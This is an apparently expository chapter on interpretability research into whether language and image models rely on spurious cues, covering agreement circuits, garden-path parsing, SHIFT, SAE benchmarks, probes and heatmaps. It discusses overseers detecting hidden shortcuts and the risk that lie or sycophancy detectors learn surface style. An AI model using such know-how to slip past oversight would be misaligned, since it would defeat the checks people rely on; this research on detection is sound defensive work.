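Linzen reports in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a Wikipedia corpus had no attractor between them, and only 0.25% had three or more. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would therefore pick the right verb at least 95% of the time, so a model trained to predict the next word loses little by following this rule.

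A model's average performance is a poor measure of its grammar. Linzen describes a network based only on attention, the design behind today's language models. It predicted the average word better than an older recurrent network, but made three times as many agreement errors on sentences with four attractors.

A model can also get the verb right by using meaning instead of grammar. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", it could choose "bark" just because parks don't bark. To rule this out, researchers replace the content words with random ones of the same type, producing sentences like "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy bark". Linzen notes that recurrent networks did worse on such nonsense, but better than they would have if they had relied only on meaning.

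Sentences with attractors are easy to write and label, unlike the missing biographies of female professors. We can therefore use a model's outputs to test whether it makes verbs agree with the nearest noun, and compare that with the results of the internal checks.

### Early attempts to trace agreement

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from its activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the second layer's memory, the probes averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the network later chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. The gap was already present at the subject, before any attractor appeared, so attractors were not the only cause of the errors.

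Giulianelli and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on this information. They paused it just after the subject, shifted its activations slightly so that the probe's prediction moved toward the correct grammatical number, and had it process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones. They needed the right answer to know which way to shift the activations, so the method wouldn't help a model in use. But the improvement is good evidence that the network's choice of verb depended on the information the probes detected.

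*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) measured the indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 by replacing each neuron's value with its value from a sentence with the opposite subject number. The effects grew toward the last layers when the verb came directly after the subject, but peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero when anything separated the two words.

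GPT-2's two mechanisms don't correspond to the spurious cue for easy sentences and the intended feature for hard ones. A single adverb was enough to produce the pattern for separated words, even though the nearest noun in "The kids gently admire" is still the subject. Finlayson and colleagues did find that the model used more of the same neurons for sentences with similar structures, as we'd expect if it tracked structure at all.

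### A circuit for agreement across a relative clause

*Sparse Feature Circuits* studied how Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does", where "managers" is the attractor. It searched for a circuit by comparing each sentence with a copy in which only the subject's number differed ("The athletes that the managers like do"). The resulting circuit has 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21.

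The model matches verbs to their subjects through two pathways. In one, SAE features in the early stages of the model detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote all verbs of the matching form. The other pathway starts the same way but also includes features that respond to the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases. These features help move the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb.

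This looks like the intended processing, because a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would not need clause boundaries. The circuit also overlaps heavily with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", so the model seems to handle the two structures in much the same way.

But the circuit leaves about four-fifths of the model's performance unexplained. Across the four agreement tasks in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, circuits with fewer than 100 parts generally explained most of the performance, so this one is unusually incomplete.

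A more basic problem is that this search could not have found the nearest-noun shortcut, because "managers" is the same in both sentences of a pair. A feature that responds only to that word has the same value in both, so its indirect effect is zero, no matter how strongly it pushes the model toward "do". To find such a feature, a researcher would have to change "managers" to "manager" and leave "athlete" alone. The benchmark contains such pairs, but they test the verb inside the clause, "like", whose subject is "managers". The circuit is evidence that Pythia-70M uses the subject's number, but not that it ignores the attractor's.

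### The same task in larger models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found much more complete circuits on the same benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, whereas *Sparse Feature Circuits* had needed around 1,500 neurons to explain even half of Pythia-70M's performance. Arora and colleagues credit the improvement to measuring neurons at an earlier point inside each layer and to a less noisy way of estimating their effects. Much of what the earlier circuits left unexplained may therefore be due to the methods rather than the model. But the sentence pairs still differed in only one noun, so the new circuits have the same limitation.

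Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They reduced the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plurals at the subject's position. The attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural from there to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the model's choice of verb form.

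Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences with prepositional phrases. Ablating the whole circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Patching it with values from a sentence with the opposite subject number had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The circuit worked about as well on relative clauses and on real sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

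Pythia-1B still chose the wrong verb in about 5% of the sentence pairs, and these errors occurred when the noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. Researchers can describe the circuit the model uses to follow the subject almost neuron by neuron, yet the nearest noun still seems to cause errors sometimes. The output test revealed this weakness, which is not visible in a circuit built from subject swaps.

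Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that "plural" SAE features affected verb number more than "singular" ones did. When they removed the plural features from the subject, Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs, and when they added these features to a singular subject, it switched to plural verbs. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the model marks plurals and treats an unmarked noun as singular. This fits the neurons in Pythia-1B, which respond about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns.

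This can mislead anyone checking whether a model relies on a property. A researcher who looked only for a "singular subject" feature could ablate it, see little change, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores singular subjects. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found more features marking plural nouns than features that affected the verb, so some of Pythia-70M's features encode number without affecting the verb.

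### How agreement changes during training

Models seem to go through a phase of matching the verb to the nearest noun before they learn to match it to the subject. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested small Pythia models at many points in training, with ten versions of each size trained from different random seeds. They scored the sentences separately by whether the subject and the noun between it and the verb were singular or plural.

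When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first almost always preferred "is", the more frequent word. Somewhere between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000 training steps, they became much better at plural subjects, except when a singular noun came just before the verb. They also became worse at singular subjects followed by a plural noun. After that, they improved on every kind of sentence.

This doesn't show in the average score, because gains on some sentences offset losses on others. Michaelov and Arnett looked only at outputs and leave open whether the models were following the nearest noun as such or just learning which words tend to follow each other. Either way, a model with a mediocre average score may be following a simple wrong rule quite consistently.

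Yao and colleagues looked inside models of the same family after this phase. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model got a median of 96.9% of sentence pairs right. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable, ending at 91.7%, but the circuits kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in the last layer carried information early on about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a different head in an earlier layer had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end. The number of neurons involved at the subject also tended to fall.

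An internal check describes only the version of the model that researchers examined. If they found a circuit at training step 2,000 and kept watching the same attention heads, they could miss most of the relevant processing later, and the outputs would give them no reason to look again.

### Two readings of one sentence

Choosing "is" or "are" is a narrow task. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how models parse whole sentences, and whether they use the parse to answer questions. They used *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers toward one structure and then turn out to have another. Their 72 sentences came in three types, with 24 of each:

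| Beginning of the sentence | Reading it suggests | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | The politician signed the bill | "The bill" starts a new clause, as in "the bill was..." |
| The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist was familiar with the song | The guitarist knew that the song was, say, too long |
| The woman brought the mail | The woman brought the mail to someone | Someone brought the mail to the woman |

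A comma or period after these words fits the suggested reading, and "was" fits the other one. Hanna and Mueller compared the probabilities that Pythia-70M gave the two continuations. These favored the suggested reading for the "signed" and "brought" sentences and the other reading for the "knew" sentences. They left the "brought" sentences out of most later tests because the model gave both continuations low probabilities when only the other reading was possible.

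They then searched for the SAE features that most affected the choice and labeled each one by hand, 155 for the "knew" sentences and 65 for the "signed" sentences. Most were word detectors, which respond to a single word and are in the earliest parts of the model. One responds only to "the" and affected the choice between readings, even though the word appears in both. The later layers contained features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, and these pushed the model toward the readings we'd expect. Some features had no clear meaning.

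To check these labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the syntactic features and watched the output. For "After the politician signed the bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". The model then preferred "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference on the "knew" sentences too. Changing an equal number of random features had no effect. They got the same result on about 15,900 sentences, so Pythia-70M relies on syntactic features when it predicts the next word. It also seems to represent both readings at once, since features for each were active on the same ambiguous sentences.

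### Correct answers without the parsing features

The comprehension questions gave a very different result. After a sentence like "The boy fed the chicken smiled", Hanna and Mueller asked a model "Did the boy smile?" (yes) and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no). Pythia-70M scored 50%, the same as a model that always gives the same answer. The much larger Gemma-2-2B scored 83.3% on the "knew" sentences and 70.9% on the "signed" sentences.

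If Gemma-2-2B answered by parsing the sentence, the features behind its answers should include some that it uses to parse. Hanna and Mueller found that the two circuits overlapped by 0% for the "knew" sentences and 0.2% for the "signed" sentences. The features with the largest effects on the answers simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and many of the "Yes" features respond to phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

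Removing the strongest parsing features barely changed the scores on the "knew" sentences. Scores on the "signed" sentences ranged from 60.4% to 79.2%, but the biggest changes came from removing features that belonged to the "brought" sentences. With only 48 questions of each type, even those changes amounted to no more than five answers.

Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma-2-2B neither reused its earlier parse nor built a new one to answer the questions. If so, this is a clear case of a model reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, even though it has syntactic features and uses them for another task. But there are several reasons to be careful about this conclusion.

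Features that always promote "Yes" or "No" can't explain a score of 83.3%, because half of the right answers are "yes" and half are "no". Something must push the model toward "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others. The search ranked features by their effect on the difference between "Yes" and "No", so features close to the output would rank high whatever had activated them. They could be the last step of a real parse, just as features that promote plural verbs are the last step of subject-verb agreement.

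The missing step could also be a crude rule. In the example about the boy, a model would get both questions right by saying "yes" only if the question is about the last verb in the sentence. If the other questions follow the same pattern, the scores can't distinguish this rule from parsing. Adding "The boy who fed the chicken smiled" would help, because the right answer to both questions would be "yes", but the last-verb rule would still give "no" for feeding the chicken.

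The circuits in the comparison were also far from complete. Pythia-70M's circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's, probably because the search missed many features that push the other way. Gemma-2-2B's parsing circuits, the ones that matter for the comparison, scored only 0.07 and 0.23. They had about 180 features each, while Hanna and Mueller estimate that a faithful circuit would need over a thousand.

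The two mechanisms could share weaker features that neither search kept, even though the two sets of features found don't overlap. Two random draws of 180 features from the same pool would share about 32 if the pool held 1,000 features and about 11 if it held 3,000, so zero overlap would be surprising if the sets were random samples of one mechanism. But the searches weren't random. One looked for the strongest effects on "was" against a comma or period, and the other looked for the strongest effects on "Yes" against "No".

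The many word detectors also don't show that a model avoids syntax. Any parser needs to know which words are in the sentence. "Signed" can take an object and "arrived" can't, so a detector for either verb supplies the information that should decide the reading. Hanna and Mueller did not test the important question, whether the detector acts through the syntactic features or bypasses them. Yao and colleagues used a suitable method in their work on agreement. They changed a neuron and measured the effect, then changed it again while holding the attention head's input fixed. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through the head. The same test on a word detector, with the subject and object features held fixed, would show how much of its effect depends on them.

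SAE features may also be a poor tool for following a parse from word to word. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 unambiguous ones. The similarity between the SAE features of related words differed sharply between the two kinds, even where it should have been about the same. A method designed to isolate what earlier words predict gave a component that hardly changed. Two tasks could therefore use the same information about a sentence's structure while sharing few SAE features.

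*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs, from 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as an object, as if they were still partly reading "the deer" as what the man hunted. Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", which makes "the deer" a subject from the start. In nine models, this left 37% of the effect on average, and in the two largest it left almost none. Replacing the activations for the rest of the sentence made little difference. Large models therefore keep a syntactic analysis of earlier words and use it when they continue the text.

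Their answers to questions seem to depend on something else. Like people, the models often answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after the garden-path sentence. Ding compared this tendency, sentence by sentence, with how much the abandoned reading affected later text. In the ten models that could answer simpler control questions, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, although both measures were consistent enough to reveal a strong relationship if there had been one. This supports Hanna and Mueller's view that a model can parse a sentence and still not base its answers on that parse, but it doesn't show what they are based on.

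## Finding a hidden cue without examples that expose it

Anyone who suspects that a model matches verbs to the nearest noun can give it a prompt like "The key to the cabinets" and check whether it continues with "are" instead of "is". Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, has posed a harder problem, in which nobody has such examples or knows the right answers to them. Marks calls it *discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*.

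### The problem and its two versions

A task such as "tell professors from nurses" covers a wide range of inputs, which we can call $D$. The overseer has samples from only an ambiguous part of that range, $D_a$, and two classifiers that agree on all of it:

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_a$$

One classifier does the intended task and the other does something else, so the first is more accurate on $D$ as a whole. The overseer has to work out which is which, and may use the classifiers' activations and general text, such as the data used to train the underlying language model. The overseer may not use labeled examples on which the classifiers disagree, because a handful of them would be enough to identify the right one.

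In the hard version, the overseer has only task inputs from $D_a$. For Models A and B, the two invented biography classifiers, those inputs include only male professors and female nurses. In the relaxed version, the overseer also has unlabeled inputs from outside $D_a$, so it can run both models on a female professor and learn that they disagree.

Anyone who reads a biography can tell what job it describes, so the missing label isn't a real obstacle here. The relaxed version matters for tasks that the overseer can't judge, and the biography task is practice for those. Researchers set aside the mixed biographies, try to find the cue without them, and then use them to check the result.

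### SHIFT, step by step

*Sparse Feature Circuits* proposes SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for the hard version of the problem. The researchers first trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses.

Next they looked for the SAE features that accounted for the classifier's accuracy on those same biographies. They estimated the indirect effect of setting each feature to zero, instead of swapping values between pairs of inputs as they had for subject-verb agreement. They measured the effect on the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so a large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. They summed each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, then averaged over biographies. The resulting circuit had 67 features.

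The researchers then inspected each of the 67 features by hand. They looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female names. Another had no clear pattern in what activated it, but it made words like "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely. A third responded to "nurse" and "nursing", which is what a profession classifier should use. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task, mostly because they related to gender.

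At this point in SHIFT, the overseer can already tell that the classifier is probably not doing the intended task, because it depends on so many gender features. The last two steps repair the classifier. The researchers first set the 55 features to zero whenever it ran. Then, in an optional step, they retrained it on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still set to zero.

Retraining on ambiguous data should help only if the ablation has removed most of the gender information, leaving profession as the easier signal to learn. If the person had overlooked several strong gender features, retraining could have increased the classifier's reliance on them.

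### Results on balanced biographies

To check the result, the researchers used a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that used only profession would predict gender correctly 50% of the time, the same as chance. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession in the group where it does worst, out of these four.

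| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

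After retraining, SHIFT matches the profession accuracy of the oracle, a classifier that had labels SHIFT did not have. On the worst group, its accuracy comes within three points of the oracle's.

The concept-bottleneck method is the only other method in the table that doesn't use balanced data. It trains a classifier that sees only how closely the model's representation of a biography matches each of a set of chosen concepts. It did surprisingly well, and its simplicity could be a reason to prefer it. However, someone has to supply the concepts at the start, whereas SHIFT begins with whatever the classifier already uses.

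The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of SAE features but gave up because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person. Even when they used the balanced set to choose the 55 neurons that mattered most for predicting gender, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. Choosing 55 SAE features the same way gave 88.5%, which equals the accuracy they had reached using human judgments without the labels.

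We can get a little more out of these figures. If $a$ is the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $d$ is the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, then profession accuracy is $(a + d)/2$. A correct profession answer is also a correct gender answer for the first two groups and a wrong one for the others, so gender accuracy is $(a + 1 - d)/2$. Solving for both gives:

| Classifier | Male professors and female nurses ($a$) | Female professors and male nurses ($d$) |
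|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The repaired classifier is less accurate than the original on the only kind of biography the overseer has, so an overseer who chose between them by accuracy would keep the original, which relies on gender.

Unlike Marks's problem, the experiment had a single bad classifier and no good one to compare it with. Marks thinks this makes the task harder, and that with two classifiers the overseer could simply prefer the one with fewer suspicious features. But a count can mislead, since Models A and B each contain one gender feature even though Model A relies on gender much more heavily. A good classifier built on a language model could also have many gender features with small effects. To know how many should cause concern, we would want someone to review the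 oracle classifier's features in the same way, ideally without knowing which classifier they came from.

### Does general text give the answer away?

One objection to calling SHIFT a solution to the hard version is that the person who labeled the features looked at general text, which contains female professors and male nurses. The labels may have been easy to assign only because that text included the combinations the researchers had removed from the task data. If so, the method is closer to the relaxed version.

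Marks replies that a person could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. A feature that activates only on female pronouns is easy to spot in any collection of biographies. The person could not strictly rule out that it activates on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but such a feature would be strange. Marks concedes that such hypotheses may be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behavior.

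This seems convincing for pronouns. In a biography, "she" and "ward" are separate words with separate activations, so we can see which of the two a feature responds to even if they always occur in the same texts. It is less convincing for properties of a text as a whole. If every biography of a nurse were written in a warmer tone, a feature that was active throughout those biographies could represent either the tone or the profession, and looking at more of them wouldn't tell us which.

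The reply also covers only the labels, not the SAE's training text. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies might never have separated gender from profession, leaving the person nothing useful to label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* is careful about what it claims here. It used no extra labeled data and no extra biographies, but it did use other unlabeled text. Marks's definition permits such text even in the hard version. The objection would be stronger for a cue that ordinary text also fails to separate from the intended feature.

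### An easy cue in a small model

Gender is among the easiest cues for a person to find. English marks it with a few very common words, and anyone can see that "beard" is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor. The labeling step would be much harder if the unwanted feature represented, for example, what people believe to be true rather than what is true.

Later work suggests how much the simplicity of the cue helped. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment and varied where in Pythia-70M they removed gender features. Profession accuracy was 59% without any ablation. Ablating features in all 16 of the original SAEs raised it to 88%, while ablating features in only the embedding SAE raised it to 86%.

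The *embedding* is the list of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before any layer processes the text. It depends only on the token, so removing gender features there has much the same effect as taking the gender out of individual words. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require understanding how the model combines words. Someone who had thought of gender could probably have achieved a lot by replacing the pronouns and first names in the biographies, but SHIFT doesn't require anyone to think of gender in advance.

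The same experiments started differently in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on its activations for male professors and female nurses, and the classifiers mostly picked up profession, scoring 86% on profession and 64% on gender in the balanced set. The researchers wanted a strong signal to remove, so they swapped the roles and ablated profession features to improve the prediction of gender, which raised gender accuracy to 83%.

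Training batch size also mattered. With large batches, the Gemma classifier's gender accuracy was below 55%, and smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two signals. So the failure that SHIFT repaired depended partly on a small model and particular training settings. The check is still necessary with the larger model, because someone with only the ambiguous biographies couldn't have known which of these outcomes they had.

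### SHIFT as a benchmark for SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues were mainly interested in testing SAEs. If an SAE separates concepts well, ablating its gender features should remove gender from a classifier and leave profession intact. Their score measures how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

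Each $A$ is the accuracy on the intended label in balanced data. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$. One SAE of a newer design, applied at one place in Pythia-70M, reached 90% profession accuracy, slightly better than the 16 older SAEs together.

To automate the test, they replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it each feature's five strongest examples and the words the feature promoted, and had it rate how closely the feature was related to each concept. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss real connections. They also offered a faster method that needs no judge and selects the features that most influence a probe trained on gender labels. This works for grading SAEs, but an overseer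 who doesn't yet suspect gender can't use it.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included this score among the eight tests in *SAEBench*, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, most designs got worse at removing the cue as they grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. This is probably because a larger SAE splits a general concept into many narrow ones, so ablating the top 20 gender features leaves others in place. The exception was a design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size. Its advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

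These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The true features behind real activations are unknown, so Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and measured how well each SAE recovered them. An ideal SAE, built directly from the true features, scored lower at removing spurious cues than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test ablated 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On Gemma-2-2B, with ten features ablated, the scores of two of the four SAEs fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test.

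*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, still uses the score to compare SAEs. Chanin's findings don't undo the biography result, which rests on measured accuracy and not on a ranking. But an overseer can't reliably tell from this score which SAE will be best at finding a hidden cue.

### Whether plain probes would do as well

If a simpler tool can expose the same cue, the SAE isn't needed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, mostly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Letting a researcher choose from both kinds of classifier did not consistently improve results over ordinary probes alone, even when examples were scarce or many labels were wrong.

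One of their datasets contained a cue that nobody had been looking for. The task was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, meaning it activated more strongly on a randomly chosen ChatGPT text than on a randomly chosen human one 82% of the time. But the feature responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. When the researchers went back to the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space.

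They had used the SAE to find the cue, but they then showed that the SAE wasn't necessary. They ran an ordinary probe, trained on the same task, over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its output was highest on punctuation, the same cue they had found with the SAE.

The same method might well have worked on the biography classifier. A classifier that relies on gender should give its most extreme outputs on passages full of "she" or "he" when run over ordinary text. This test needs no labels, mixed biographies or interpretation of the model's internal features. The SAE does have an advantage in principle, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. A probe's output combines everything the probe uses, while an SAE can list several features separately, including weaker ones that never dominate the output.

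They also tried a method similar to SHIFT. For three tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight SAE features by relevance and dropped the ones that seemed spurious. In two of the tasks, using only the top feature instead of all eight raised AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05. These gains were small compared with how much the classifiers had lost on the new data.

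Much of the loss instead occurred because relevant features stopped working, and removing features that look irrelevant can't fix that. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a text, one feature that a reviewer would have approved as relevant had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

### Predicting which feature a classifier will learn

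The biography classifiers on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B picked up different signals from the same kind of data. In a set of experiments in 2026, researchers examined whether such outcomes are predictable. They trained classifiers on passages that were either code with the natural-language parts in Spanish or ordinary prose in English, then tested the classifiers on English code and Spanish prose. The classifiers sorted the passages by language, not by whether they were code.

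The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including tone, formality, medical subject matter and lying. They could build 663 pairs, and they trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose). For each pair they measured how strongly the classifier favored one feature over the other on the mixed passages, in log-odds. It turned out that they could give every feature a single number, its *strength*, such that

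$$\text{preference for feature } i \text{ over feature } j \approx s_i - s_j$$

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. To test it, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. Their predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the whole model (Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model) and for 96.5% when they trained only a probe.

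This helps an overseer somewhat with the hard version of Marks's problem. If we know how strongly gender and profession each compete with other features, we can guess which one a classifier will learn from ambiguous biographies without seeing any where the two disagree. But we have to think of gender first, and knowing which feature is likely to win doesn't establish what a particular classifier has learned.

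Features that matter for safety, including lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI, were among the weakest. Making the lies more blatant made almost no difference to the probes. If every lie in a lie detector's training data happened to be in an informal style, the detector would probably learn to detect the style.

A feature's strength also depends on the training method. Its strength for probes was only weakly related to its strength for fine-tuning, and mostly reflected how far the feature moved the model's average activation. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuned classifiers toward it but barely affected probes. Sometimes the direction of the correlation also mattered. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, fine-tuning taught the model to detect mood, but when the pairing was reversed, the model learned to detect confidence. The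 researchers couldn't explain why.

An AI system did most of this work under human direction. The person in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The high success rate on pairs left out of the calculation would be the hardest result to get by accident.

### Looking for cues in the text instead

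Another approach searches the data, rather than the activations, for suspicious patterns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns that recur in them but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern, such as a sentence containing "never", as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

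An association between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't show that a classifier relies on the pattern, so UNMASK tests the classifier in two ways. It first takes examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often. For patterns that pass this test, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier relies on the pattern, the probability it gives the associated label should fall.

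Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and the related model RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the data, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was very strongly associated with a label, but by this test neither model relied on it.

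UNMASK doesn't solve the hard version of Marks's problem as it stands. Its first test of the classifier needs labeled examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and the ambiguous biographies contain none, because every nurse is "she" and no professor is. An optional filter would make matters worse. It discards patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a class, on the assumption that they help define the class, so it would discard a perfect cue too.

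The rewriting step has no such requirement. If GPT-4o changes "she" to "he" throughout a nurse's biography, the correct label is still known because the job hasn't changed. So the missing examples are easy to make when someone can name and edit the cue. But in a check of 100 rewritten sentence pairs, only 94 kept their original correct label. A rewrite can also change other things along with the pattern, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

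They also point out that the method can't find cues, such as topic or style, that don't fit a simple true-or-false rule about the text. An SAE might have a feature for a warm tone even though nobody could write short code to detect one. Someone would still have to recognize that the feature represents tone and decide that tone shouldn't count.

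## What internal checks found in image classifiers

A spurious cue in a photograph, such as a watermark in a corner or the water behind a bird, often occupies particular pixels. Researchers can therefore start by finding which part of the picture a classifier's answer came from.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. Both scored very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

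To see what the classifiers were responding to, the researchers made *heatmaps*, which color each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. If unit $j$ has received the share $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer before contributed to it, then unit $i$ gets

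$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive shares of 4 and 2. The shares of all the pixels add up to the output score.

For horse pictures, the neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags were typical of horse pictures, because people rarely look through thousands of training images.

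A heatmap divides up a score without changing the picture, so a bright corner only suggests that the tag matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by cutting the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

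Someone had to look at heatmaps one by one to find the tag. To reduce this work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). It makes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups, in which the classifier responded to:

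- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- a source tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding

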